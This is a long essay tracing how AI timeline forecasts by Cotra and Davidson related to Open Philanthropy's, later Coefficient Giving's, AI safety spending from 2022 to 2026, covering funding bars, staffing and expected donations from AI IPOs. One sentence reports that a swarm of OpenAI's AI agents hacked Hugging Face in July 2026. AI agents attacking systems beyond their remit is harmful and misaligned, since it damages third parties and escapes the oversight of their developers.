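In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Three months later, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. When it resumed, it applied a standard that nearly half of its recent longtermist spending would not have met. If timelines had been the main influence on its budget, the foundation should have spent faster during this period.

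### Cotra's new dates

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) described fairly gradual changes in her thinking since she drafted the report. No single event prompted them, and she expected the new numbers to be volatile too.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
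| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, the year Karnofsky had chosen in 2016, rose from 15 to 35 percent. Her odds roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65, which means she thought that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

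Her main reason was that she now thought the first transformative system would only need to automate most of the work of AI research. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. If people working alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

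This change also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had favoured longer ones partly because a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and she had seen little evidence that training models to do this was getting cheaper. But a model that writes machine learning code might not need that ability, because it can learn from existing code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program.

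She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Training it would take about 30 times less compute than her short-horizon anchor, because its horizon would be about one second rather than 32.

Her remaining reasons were less fundamental:

- The report had extended past trends in chips, algorithms and budgets without asking what caused them. If AI products make money, investors will pay for more research, and AI may do some of that research itself, so all three could improve faster than the trends suggest.
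- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. The report gave an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, and two more years without a major setback made her slightly more confident of that.
- AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. She was unsure how much this should move her, because she had not followed individual advances closely.
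- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, multiply to a factor of nearly ten. With the report's default trends, that brings the date forward by a little over two years.

Cotra also had two reasons to lengthen her timelines. DeepMind researchers had found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, faster than she had assumed, so a brain-sized model would need more data. Companies had also done less to sell language models than she expected, though OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 soon weakened this second reason.

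Several readers questioned the numbers. One pointed out that they imply a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that training budgets were growing quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so forever, and that if the boom ended without transformative AI, each later year would add less computation and therefore less probability. The reader agreed that growth would slow, but said nobody could be confident enough of a slowdown around 2040 to justify so sharp a drop.

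Another reader challenged the main reason, arguing that much AI research consists of waiting for large experiments to run and that some recent benchmark records had come from simple techniques and massive amounts of computation. Replacing the researchers with AI would not make the computers faster. AI could still speed up its own development under this constraint, but a tenfold acceleration would be much harder to reach.

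### What she thought the foundation should do about it

The new median raises the best yearly share from 2.3 to 3.8 percent under the simple formula for the pace of spending. Cotra doubted that the change made much practical difference. She wrote that, in theory, the foundation should now give more of its money to AI relative to other dangers such as pandemics. But it had already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it had limited capacity to find and assess grants.

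She expected the largest effect to be on her own behaviour. She would be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. She was also considering whether fairly limited AI systems could make rapid progress on alignment in the last months or year before more dangerous ones existed.

Cotra had little reason to play down her own forecast, so this is good evidence that a ten-year change in her median did not alter the AI budget in the summer of 2022. It is weaker evidence about the period after that, because money soon became scarcer.

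### Davidson's model of the last few years

Cotra credited Tom Davidson with developing the point about AI speeding up AI research. Davidson published his model in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where "takeoff" is the period in which AI approaches and then surpasses human ability. A contributor to the project later said that its basic model existed by December 2021, and Cotra's acknowledgement confirms that Davidson's research was influencing the foundation's timelines before ChatGPT appeared.

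Davidson adopted the framework of the biological anchors report, in which AI improves continuously as developers use more computation and better algorithms. He added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the work of research speeds up research, which produces AI that can do more of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the inputs to Davidson's model. Epoch wrote the code and ran the simulations.

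A small calculation, much simpler than Davidson's, gives an idea of the effect. Suppose AI can already do a fifth of the work of AI research, and ten more years of research at the human pace would produce AI that can do all of it. Suppose too that the automated share rises evenly as the research advances, and that AI does its share instantly. The share left for people falls from 0.8 to zero, so it averages 0.4, and the ten years of research take only four:

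10 × 0.4 = 4 years

If half of the time in research goes on waiting for experiments to run, AI can shorten only the other half:

5 + (5 × 0.4) = 7 years

The date moves closer in both cases, but much less when computers are the bottleneck.

Davidson's forecast for the whole economy was similarly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 explanation of his model, gives about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. AI well beyond human ability would follow within another year.

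A three-year warning period undermines Karnofsky's 2016 argument for saving money until transformative AI looked clearly imminent. If the clear sign is AI doing a fifth of all jobs, that leaves very little time to build the organisations that would use the money. Cotra had placed the best funding opportunities five to ten years before transformative AI. On Davidson's forecast, that period would end before AI could do a fifth of jobs.

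The model also inherited a weak assumption about algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on the growth of training budgets and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 14-fold at 30 percent a year and about 59,000-fold at 200 percent.

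Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would become more efficient later proved to be her most inaccurate input. In 2020 she already had evidence of a faster rate. The computation needed to match a well-known image recognition program had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. A reader of her 2022 revision questioned her estimate, saying he had heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

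### A contest for opposing views

In 2023, while its own researchers were shortening their AI timelines, Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which paid outsiders for essays that would influence its views on AI risk. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had awarded a prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, for work that posed an especially strong challenge to the foundation's thinking.

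The institute had held a tournament whose participants included "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Some of their other forecasts could be used as inputs to Cotra's 2020 model, which then gave the chance that developers could afford the computation for transformative AI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
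|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, on AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts, on AGI | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | About 3% | About 20% | 61% |
| Cotra's own view, August 2022 | About 15% | About 60% | Not stated |

The rows forecast different events, so they are only roughly comparable. The third row still shows how much the original forecast depended on its inputs. With other people's expectations about technology and spending, the same model gave a probability of about 20 percent by 2050, compared with about 50 percent with Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters stopped updating their answers at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

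Critics complained that the contest's prizes went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. One reason may be that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's mind, and the foundation already took AI risk seriously, so the most direct challenge was to argue that the danger was small or distant. But an essay arguing for transformative AI by 2030, ten years before Cotra's median, would also have challenged the foundation's view, with more urgent consequences for its budget. The prizes are poor evidence of what the foundation's leaders believed, and Berger's review does not connect them to a change in grants.

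### Less money, and a higher bar

The foundation's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still owned a lot of Meta stock. By March 2024 they had recovered about half the loss, which left them 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to double its giving in 2022, but changed its plans midway through the year and recommended over $650 million.

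FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Open Philanthropy had received no money from FTX, but it had been counting on the Future Fund to share the work. Berger later said that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. After the collapse, he cut his estimate of total future philanthropic funding for these problems by more than half.

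That month, Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. The foundation would keep its existing promises and still make some urgent grants. He said it should raise its funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar for a grant, because more projects would now be asking Open Philanthropy for money, it had less to give, and the number of people doing longtermist work was growing.

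Some readers of the announcement drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that the same people and projects still existed but there was now much less money for them, so an extra dollar should do more good than usual. One argued that the foundation should increase its longtermist spending considerably over the next year. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth funding, and that some projects should close.

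The two positions are less opposed than they seem. If good projects lose their funder, the remaining funder can reject more applications and still have better uses for its money than before, so it has reason to raise both its bar and its budget. Open Philanthropy raised its bar first and took more than a year to announce a decision on its budget.

### How the foundation set the new bar

The pause lasted only a month or so. In January 2023, Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how the foundation had chosen its new bar:

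1. The leader of each longtermist team ranked the grants it had made over the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list. He also included some grants by FTX funders. Where the first million dollars of a grant seemed more valuable than the next, staff could rank the two separately.
2. The foundation estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted to exhaust its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, a 20-year plan spends about 8 percent of the initial capital every year, and a 50-year plan spends about 5.5 percent.
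3. Staff divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier and everything above it with that budget. They agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

By value, about 40 percent of the foundation's longtermist grants from those 18 months would have met the standard for the top four tiers, and about 70 percent would have reached at least the fifth. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55 percent would still have been funded. He stressed that the other grants had not been bad, and he expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise because there were so many new applicants.

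One grant that would no longer have qualified helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made money seem plentiful and lowered the foundation's bar when it agreed to the grant. The foundation later asked the owner to sell. Berger did not think a funder should avoid all such cases. In his view, if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding falls by half, it had been spending too cautiously.

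Karnofsky's method spreads the money over 20 to 50 years and does not include a date for transformative AI. Under a 50-year plan starting in 2022, the foundation would still have about 87 percent of its initial capital unspent in 2040, Cotra's new median for transformative AI. Under a 20-year plan, it would have about 15 percent left.

Actual spending was below both plans. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it would be on course to use up the capital in about 20 years, which implies current spending of about 4 percent of the capital a year, close to the 3.8 percent that the simple formula gives for a 2040 median. The match is probably a coincidence, since nobody at the foundation described using such a formula.

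He explained why the foundation did not follow the theoretical approach to setting the bar, which is to estimate the good each grant would do and compare it with the good done by the last dollar spent. He had made and seen several attempts at this, and none had produced recommendations he understood and believed well enough to act on. Cotra's estimates of the value of the last longtermist dollar had been part of the same effort. They apparently never became the basis of a budget, so her timelines could not affect spending in one of the most direct ways.

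The 2018 division had provisionally given longtermist work at least half of all capital. By the end of 2022, it had received about 30 percent of the money allocated, and Karnofsky planned on a final share of 30 to 50 percent. He called this assumption conservative because the foundation was reconsidering the division and might settle on more than half.

### The plan to double

That review began at the end of 2022 and ended with a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz on how to split their money between global health and wellbeing and the longtermist portfolio, renamed "global catastrophic risks". Berger gave three reasons for moving more of the money to catastrophic risks.

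A smaller fortune was one of them. The foundation thought its global health grants were clustered close to its bar, while the expected value of its catastrophic risk grants varied widely. Raising the bar slightly would therefore exclude many global health grants but few catastrophic risk grants, so most of the cuts should fall on global health when money is short.

The collapse of the Future Fund also raised the funding bar for work on catastrophic risks, though hardly at all for malaria. Open Philanthropy assumed by default that returns to spending are logarithmic, so losing half of a field's expected funding doubles the value of an extra dollar.

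The third was AI itself. Governments had begun to hold summits, found safety institutes and consider laws, which made useful work easier to do, while other philanthropists were still giving little. Berger also said that the rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes. Some colleagues had already thought such breakthroughs likely and were less surprised. His change of mind clearly affected how money was divided, but he attributed it to AI progress and did not mention the biological anchors report.

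The foundation kept the higher bar and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks "over the next few years", provided it could find enough good grants. Berger estimated that the number of opportunities above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year, a rate that would double it in less than two years, although there were signs of a slowdown. The foundation expected to reconsider the division before the end of 2026.

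Most of the immediate cuts fell on global health. The foundation reduced its support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $300 million in 2021 to $100 million a year. GiveWell (2023) told its donors that Open Philanthropy thought as highly of its recommendations as before. But Open Philanthropy had less money for global health and wellbeing as a whole, because its assets had fallen and its strategy had shifted towards other areas. It also wanted to keep more of the remaining money for its own programmes, such as farm animal welfare and medical research. The move towards catastrophic risks was therefore only one reason for GiveWell's loss.

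The doubling plan was slow for people who thought transformative AI might arrive soon. Cotra already put the chance of it at 15 percent by 2030, so a budget that took three years to double might reach its new level with only a few years left. Doubling a 4 percent spending rate would bring it to 8 percent, which is about the rate at which a funder would already be spending under even Cook's more cautious calculation.

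Berger answered with the condition attached to the plan, that he did not want to increase the budget by accepting worse grants. Money for AI safety is easy to waste when few people are ready to use it. This is a reasonable defence of the bar, but it doesn't explain why there were so few people to find and assess grants.

### The missing staff

Berger reported that the foundation's grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them had only doubled. He thought the foundation had hired too slowly and so missed some of the opportunities that the new interest in AI created. Its hiring process was careful and demanding, and the field was too small to supply many experienced candidates.

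Those figures don't fit a simple link between shorter timelines and higher spending. Catastrophic risk grants grew fastest in the years when Cotra's median forecast was 2050. In 2023, when her median was 2040 and ChatGPT was in the news, Berger wrote that this funding "hasn't increased much yet". Open Philanthropy expanded that year mostly by hiring.

The foundation also lost Karnofsky, who had argued longest for its work on AI. In 2023 he took leave to work on AI risk directly, then gave up his post as co-chief executive to do so full-time. Berger became sole chief executive in July, and Karnofsky stayed for a while as director of AI strategy. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced in its summer newsletter that he had left to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

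Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic. When he left, he wrote that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. His career is the clearest example of someone at Open Philanthropy acting on the belief that AI was urgent. But his departure meant he stopped working on the budget just as the foundation was trying to expand it. Howie Lempel, who had recently returned after seven years elsewhere, became the interim head of catastrophic risks.

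Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved at the same time. Berger wrote that some decisions staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. *An update from Good Ventures* reports that the couple's foundation would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and did not plan to enter new ones soon. The foundation still meant to increase its giving through Open Philanthropy. Staff now also had to convince the funders of a forecast about AI before it could change the size of the budget.

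### Grants in 2023

Open Philanthropy's total giving passed $750 million in 2023, but Berger gave no separate figure for AI. His remark about the catastrophic risks portfolio suggests that AI spending did not rise much either. So does 22tom's count of technical safety funding, which peaked in 2022.

The foundation's most distinctive AI initiative that year was a request for proposals to build benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In a companion request, it sought research and forecasts on the effects of language models. The technical team later spent roughly $25 million on agent benchmarks. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were already using some of these benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist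 with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics.

Cotra was leading the technical grants by then, and the benchmarks fit her interests well. In her 2022 revision she had written that her brain-based method was little help in predicting what AI would be able to do in the near future. Tests on real tasks could provide evidence about that. She had also come to think that AI capable of doing AI research would be the decisive step, and such an AI would have to work as an agent. This is the closest connection in these years between her thinking about timelines and a large group of grants, but it is an inference, because Berger presented the request as a way to understand the wave of new models and tools.

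### "Too slow"

In his March 2024 review, Berger expected AI to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades". In his review a year later, he wrote that timelines seemed to have shortened, and that Cotra had stopped managing technical grants so she could track what AI could do and plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

In the 2024 review he had regretted slow hiring, but in 2025 he wrote that the rate of spending on technical safety research, roughly $50 million in 2024, had itself been "too slow". He said the foundation should have begun expanding it sooner and was now trying to catch up.

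Berger gave two main causes. First, the foundation had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an experienced outsider to lead the technical team had failed. Peter Favaloro, who had helped build the model of near-termist spending, took over from Cotra in late 2024. Second, the foundation had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and was too slow to notice that better AI was making such research more productive. More capable models let researchers look for dangerous behaviour they could previously only predict, and test ways to prevent it.

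Berger did not blame a late median forecast for transformative AI. Even with an accurate forecast, Open Philanthropy would have needed a team leader and evidence that technical research had become more useful. But the timelines may still have contributed, because a foundation that expected transformative AI by 2030 would have had much stronger reasons to solve its hiring problem in 2021, or to accept less experienced staff and a lower bar. Berger was also partly responsible for the decisions he is judging, and difficulty in hiring is easier to admit than a mistaken view of the future.

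In the same review, he called it a "central (and open) question" whether the foundation should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of AI. The answer would depend largely on whether staff could find projects that could use the money quickly and well.

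## From $168 million to over $1 billion a year, 2024–2026

In 2025 Berger left open whether the foundation should advise Good Ventures to spend much faster because of AI. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, and by September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year, about six times its 2024 total. That went far beyond the earlier plan to double spending on catastrophic risks over a few years. But the foundation was raising its giving to global health just as steeply, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to AI timelines.

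### The yearly totals

The AI and biosecurity figures come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving. In its newsletter, Coefficient Giving credited the post to its president, Emily Oehlsen. She had taken charge of these grants 18 months earlier, after leading the foundation's work on global health and farm animals.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
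|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (expected) |
| Technical AI safety team alone | $46 million | $157 million | Not stated |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One or two very large grants can produce a monthly total that high, so it is a poor guide to the usual pace.

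The technical team's figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which Berger wrote in March. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025. If Oehlsen's series includes all of them, they account for about 60 percent of that year's increase.

Other counts differ. A bulletin for people seeking AI safety funding, for example, gives about $400 million for 2025. It adds up published grants from two of the foundation's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks generally. Oehlsen listed technical safety, security and field-building as the areas her series covers, but not governance or policy, so the bulletin probably includes some grants she left out. It may also miss some she counted, because the foundation does not publish every grant. The bulletin counted 226 grants, barely more than the technical team alone reported.

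A commitment can also cover several years. In her post, Oehlsen described grants to three organisations of $160 million, $68 million over three years and more than $70 million over two years, which together come to almost $300 million. If the foundation counts them in full in 2026, as it has usually done, the recipients will spend much of that year's billion in 2027 or later.

### Shorter timelines

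Berger had worked mostly on global health, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He wrote in his March letter that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, but now thought continued fast progress looked like the default. He admitted that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

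His evidence was about existing systems. Epoch's index of AI capabilities showed no sign of slowing. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had found that the length of the software tasks the models could complete seemed to be growing faster. AI had also begun to do large engineering projects, such as building a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Berger warned in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can also drive bubbles.

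Oehlsen gave similar reasons in September. She thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and wrote that many experts now expected it sooner than they had before. Her own timelines had shortened largely because of four things:

- rapid progress in what AI could do
- the rise of agentic coding, in which AI systems write and test software over many steps with little help
- unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies
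- her own daily use of AI

Oehlsen cited no estimate from the biological anchors report, or any other numerical forecast. She could judge by products that people were already using and paying for, whereas Cotra, six years earlier, had tried to estimate the cost of training a machine that nobody had built.

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who wrote the foundation's main forecasts, also left in 2025, and Berger wrote that he was very sad to lose them. He felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture work on AI into plans for grants, and said rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for 2026. Meanwhile, the foundation was paying outsiders for some of the evidence it relied on, including Epoch, which received the $68 million grant and whose index Berger had cited.

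Oehlsen also thought that most of the foundation's AI work was worth doing even if transformative AI is far off. This limits how much of the increase in spending short timelines can explain. If a grant meets the funding bar whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, the date mainly affects how soon the foundation should make it.

The argument for AI safety had also become less speculative, and by 2026 the foundation's leaders no longer needed to argue from a small probability. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger told Ben Smith (2026), the editor of the news site Semafor, that the foundation had originally taken up AI safety because "it's a low probability, but a really big outcome." That was the reasoning behind Karnofsky's 10 percent.

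### Larger grants and fewer signatures

In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. The teams could give more money to organisations they already funded or create new ones that would grow later. Both took staff time, but new organisations initially took far more per dollar. He hoped giving would rise, but preferred growth in 2027 and 2028 if he had to choose. Six months later, Oehlsen expected the AI total to almost triple.

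Spending grew partly because the foundation changed how it approved grants. George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for catastrophic risks, and his colleague Ryan Fugate led a project that spring to speed up the process. Staff shortened their investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar for funding. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

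Coefficient Giving cited an extreme example of how quickly it made grants. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wanted to set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Twelve days after first speaking with him, the foundation approved an initial $10 million.

Grants also became much larger. Most of the grants over $20 million that the foundation had ever made to reduce catastrophic risks came in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand rigorous alignment research. That was nearly as much as the foundation's AI total for 2024.

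Epoch's $68 million grant was more than double what the foundation had given it over the previous four years. Epoch was roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on benchmarks and data and adding research on the economics of AI. The grant comes to about $23 million a year, compared with the $2 million Epoch received in 2022.

Redwood Research received more than $70 million for two years. It had received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Redwood was one of the groups OpenAI brought in afterward. Berger said such independent expertise would not exist without philanthropy.

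The foundation also tried to get new organisations started. On the day Oehlsen's post appeared, it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other dangerous industries, such as aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance, which has auditors and deposit insurance. The foundation wanted founders to build equivalents for AI. Oehlsen thought many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

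According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity. In October it announced that it would donate any shares it received in them to the malaria charity. It intended this to keep its AI policy work independent, since neither it nor Good Ventures would by default keep a financial interest in the companies.

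The clearest organisational response to short timelines is a team that Claire Zabel launched in 2025 to work out what the foundation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March 2026 she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects. The other AI teams specialise by subject and divide their efforts among different possible arrival dates, so the foundation did not reorganise all its AI work around an early arrival.

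The faster process could also lead to worse grants. The foundation had once lowered its bar because it expected money from FTX. In 2026 it was again expecting a lot of money from other donors, and fewer people were checking each grant. Oehlsen wrote that the foundation would put impact ahead of the amount it spent, and would keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It will take years to find out whether grants like Resolution's were good.

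### Too few grantmakers

In 2021 Cotra and Karnofsky had complained that there was too little to fund. By 2026 the foundation had more promising projects than its staff could assess, and Oehlsen called staff time the main limit on its impact.

Some of the foundation's early grants had helped create the new supply. The training programme MATS had five fellows in its first class and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it ran several classes a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reported that more than 80 percent of its former participants worked full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who cited these figures, disclosed that his wife worked at MATS.

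Better models had also made technical safety research more productive, and by early 2025 the technical team thought a lack of money and talent was limiting progress more than a lack of useful ideas. The team published a detailed request for proposals, which helped it more than triple its grants that year. More capable AI can therefore lead to more spending even if forecasts stay the same.

When the AI teams advertised for grantmakers in May 2026, they wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If they hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. They had recently extended the deadline because too few people had applied, and they often hired fewer people than planned. Berger had explained in March that some candidates could instead earn millions of dollars a year working on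 safety at an AI company, which those candidates considered about as useful as grantmaking.

The shortage also led staff to close a request for proposals. As their timelines shortened, they spent less time responding to applications and more time looking for gaps in the field, deciding what kind of organisation would fill each one and recruiting someone to found it. Many of the gaps had not attracted good applications. For example, staff wanted a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewing grants, and they did not have enough people to do both.

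Here staff explicitly cited shorter timelines as a reason for changing their work. The effect on total spending is less clear, because the new work takes more staff hours per dollar granted.

One reader of the job notice did not believe that money had to go unspent. The reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that a smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions after a month or two of investigation. The reader asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if these grantmakers could do it well.

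A staff member replied that an organisation might want money from other donors to depend less on a single one, or might be waiting its turn for a review. It might also be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the foundation's bar. New hires would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which temporary staff could not do as easily.

The reply is reasonable, but it means the shortage depends partly on the foundation's standards. With a lower bar or less investigation, the same staff could give away more. A funder that was sure transformative AI would arrive within three years might choose to do that. Coefficient Giving had loosened its procedures, but it still preferred to leave some money unspent.

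### Biosecurity and global health

Biosecurity grants grew about as fast as AI grants, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. AI explains part of this growth. In its request for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. The foundation was also worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, a danger that does not depend on transformative AI arriving early.

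Biosecurity funding was still much smaller than AI funding, although Cotra had once thought biosecurity could more easily use very large sums. In 2025 the foundation committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity.

Global health is a stronger test of whether timelines drove the growth. The foundation had earlier cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for that year to $1 billion. In November, Otis Reid, who leads the foundation's work on global health and wellbeing, announced a further commitment of $3.5 billion for the following two years in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026). Of that, $2 billion was for malaria.

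The foundation's largest grant of any kind also went to fighting malaria. In August 2026, it and GiveWell together gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, much more than the $160 million for Resolution.

Reid gave reasons for the increase that did not involve AI timelines. The main one was that Moskovitz and Tuna had long wanted to give faster. The foundation also expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. Its models suggested that funders do the most good by spreading money evenly over time, so that each year's best opportunities get funded. If later years will have plenty of money, the foundation should spend some of its own sooner. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums.

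An early date for transformative AI could in principle also be a reason to spend faster on malaria, but Reid did not use this argument, and his own reasons are enough to explain the increase. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a discussion between Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, at an event in July 2026. Reich said that if advanced AI brought abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes might still need charity, which would strengthen the case for giving now.

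The couple's wish to spend faster presumably helped the AI budget too. Berger wrote in his March letter that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, a pace that would eventually use up their fortune. But the similar growth in AI and global health funding does not prove they had the same cause. GiveWell had more good opportunities than money, so a larger budget could raise its funding almost immediately. The AI teams were short of staff and had to change how they worked before they could spend much more.

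In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the money already in Good Ventures at about $10 billion, with more in other charitable accounts. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That is a little under 10 percent of the combined $21 billion, close to the rate the simple spending formula gives when the median date is six years away. The similarity is weak evidence that the foundation followed its timelines, because much of the money was for global health and some came from other donors.

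The foundation's 2026 commitments to AI and to GiveWell's recommendations already total more than $2 billion, but it does not turn commitments into grants immediately. By the end of November, it had funded only about $373 million of the $1 billion it committed to GiveWell's recommendations for that year.

### The expected donors

Oehlsen's other reason for urgency, which Reid also gave for malaria, was a possible wave of new philanthropy. Much of it would come from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, had estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10 percent of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, as much as four or five Gates Foundations give.

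Oehlsen argued that AI safety organisations needed to be ready to use this money when it came. They need time to hire and make plans, so a dollar received now is worth more to them than one received in two years. In 2016 Karnofsky had seen a reason to save, since he expected good AI grants to become more plentiful, but ten years later the foundation expected to have more money and took that as a reason to spend.

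Berger was less certain about the amount. He said at the July event that both the value of the companies and the rate of giving could turn out very differently. Reich thought the rich had historically given away about 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth each year. At 1.5 percent, $370 billion would produce only about $5.5 billion a year. Berger did not consider the 10 percent rate unreasonable, but he expected well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his.

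Anthropic went public that autumn at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders planned to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Many employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until the following spring. Coefficient Giving therefore made its large 2026 commitments before most of the expected money could arrive.

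In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' value. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, asked what would happen if the companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that existing funders, including Moskovitz, also had much of their money invested in AI.

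A crash would weaken both of Oehlsen's arguments for urgency. The new donors would have much less to give, and a collapse in revenue would be evidence that transformative AI was further off. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because AI safety funding would also be worth less in that case. But organisations that had expanded because of the 2026 grants would still have salaries to pay.

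## The dispute over whether the report's median governed the grants

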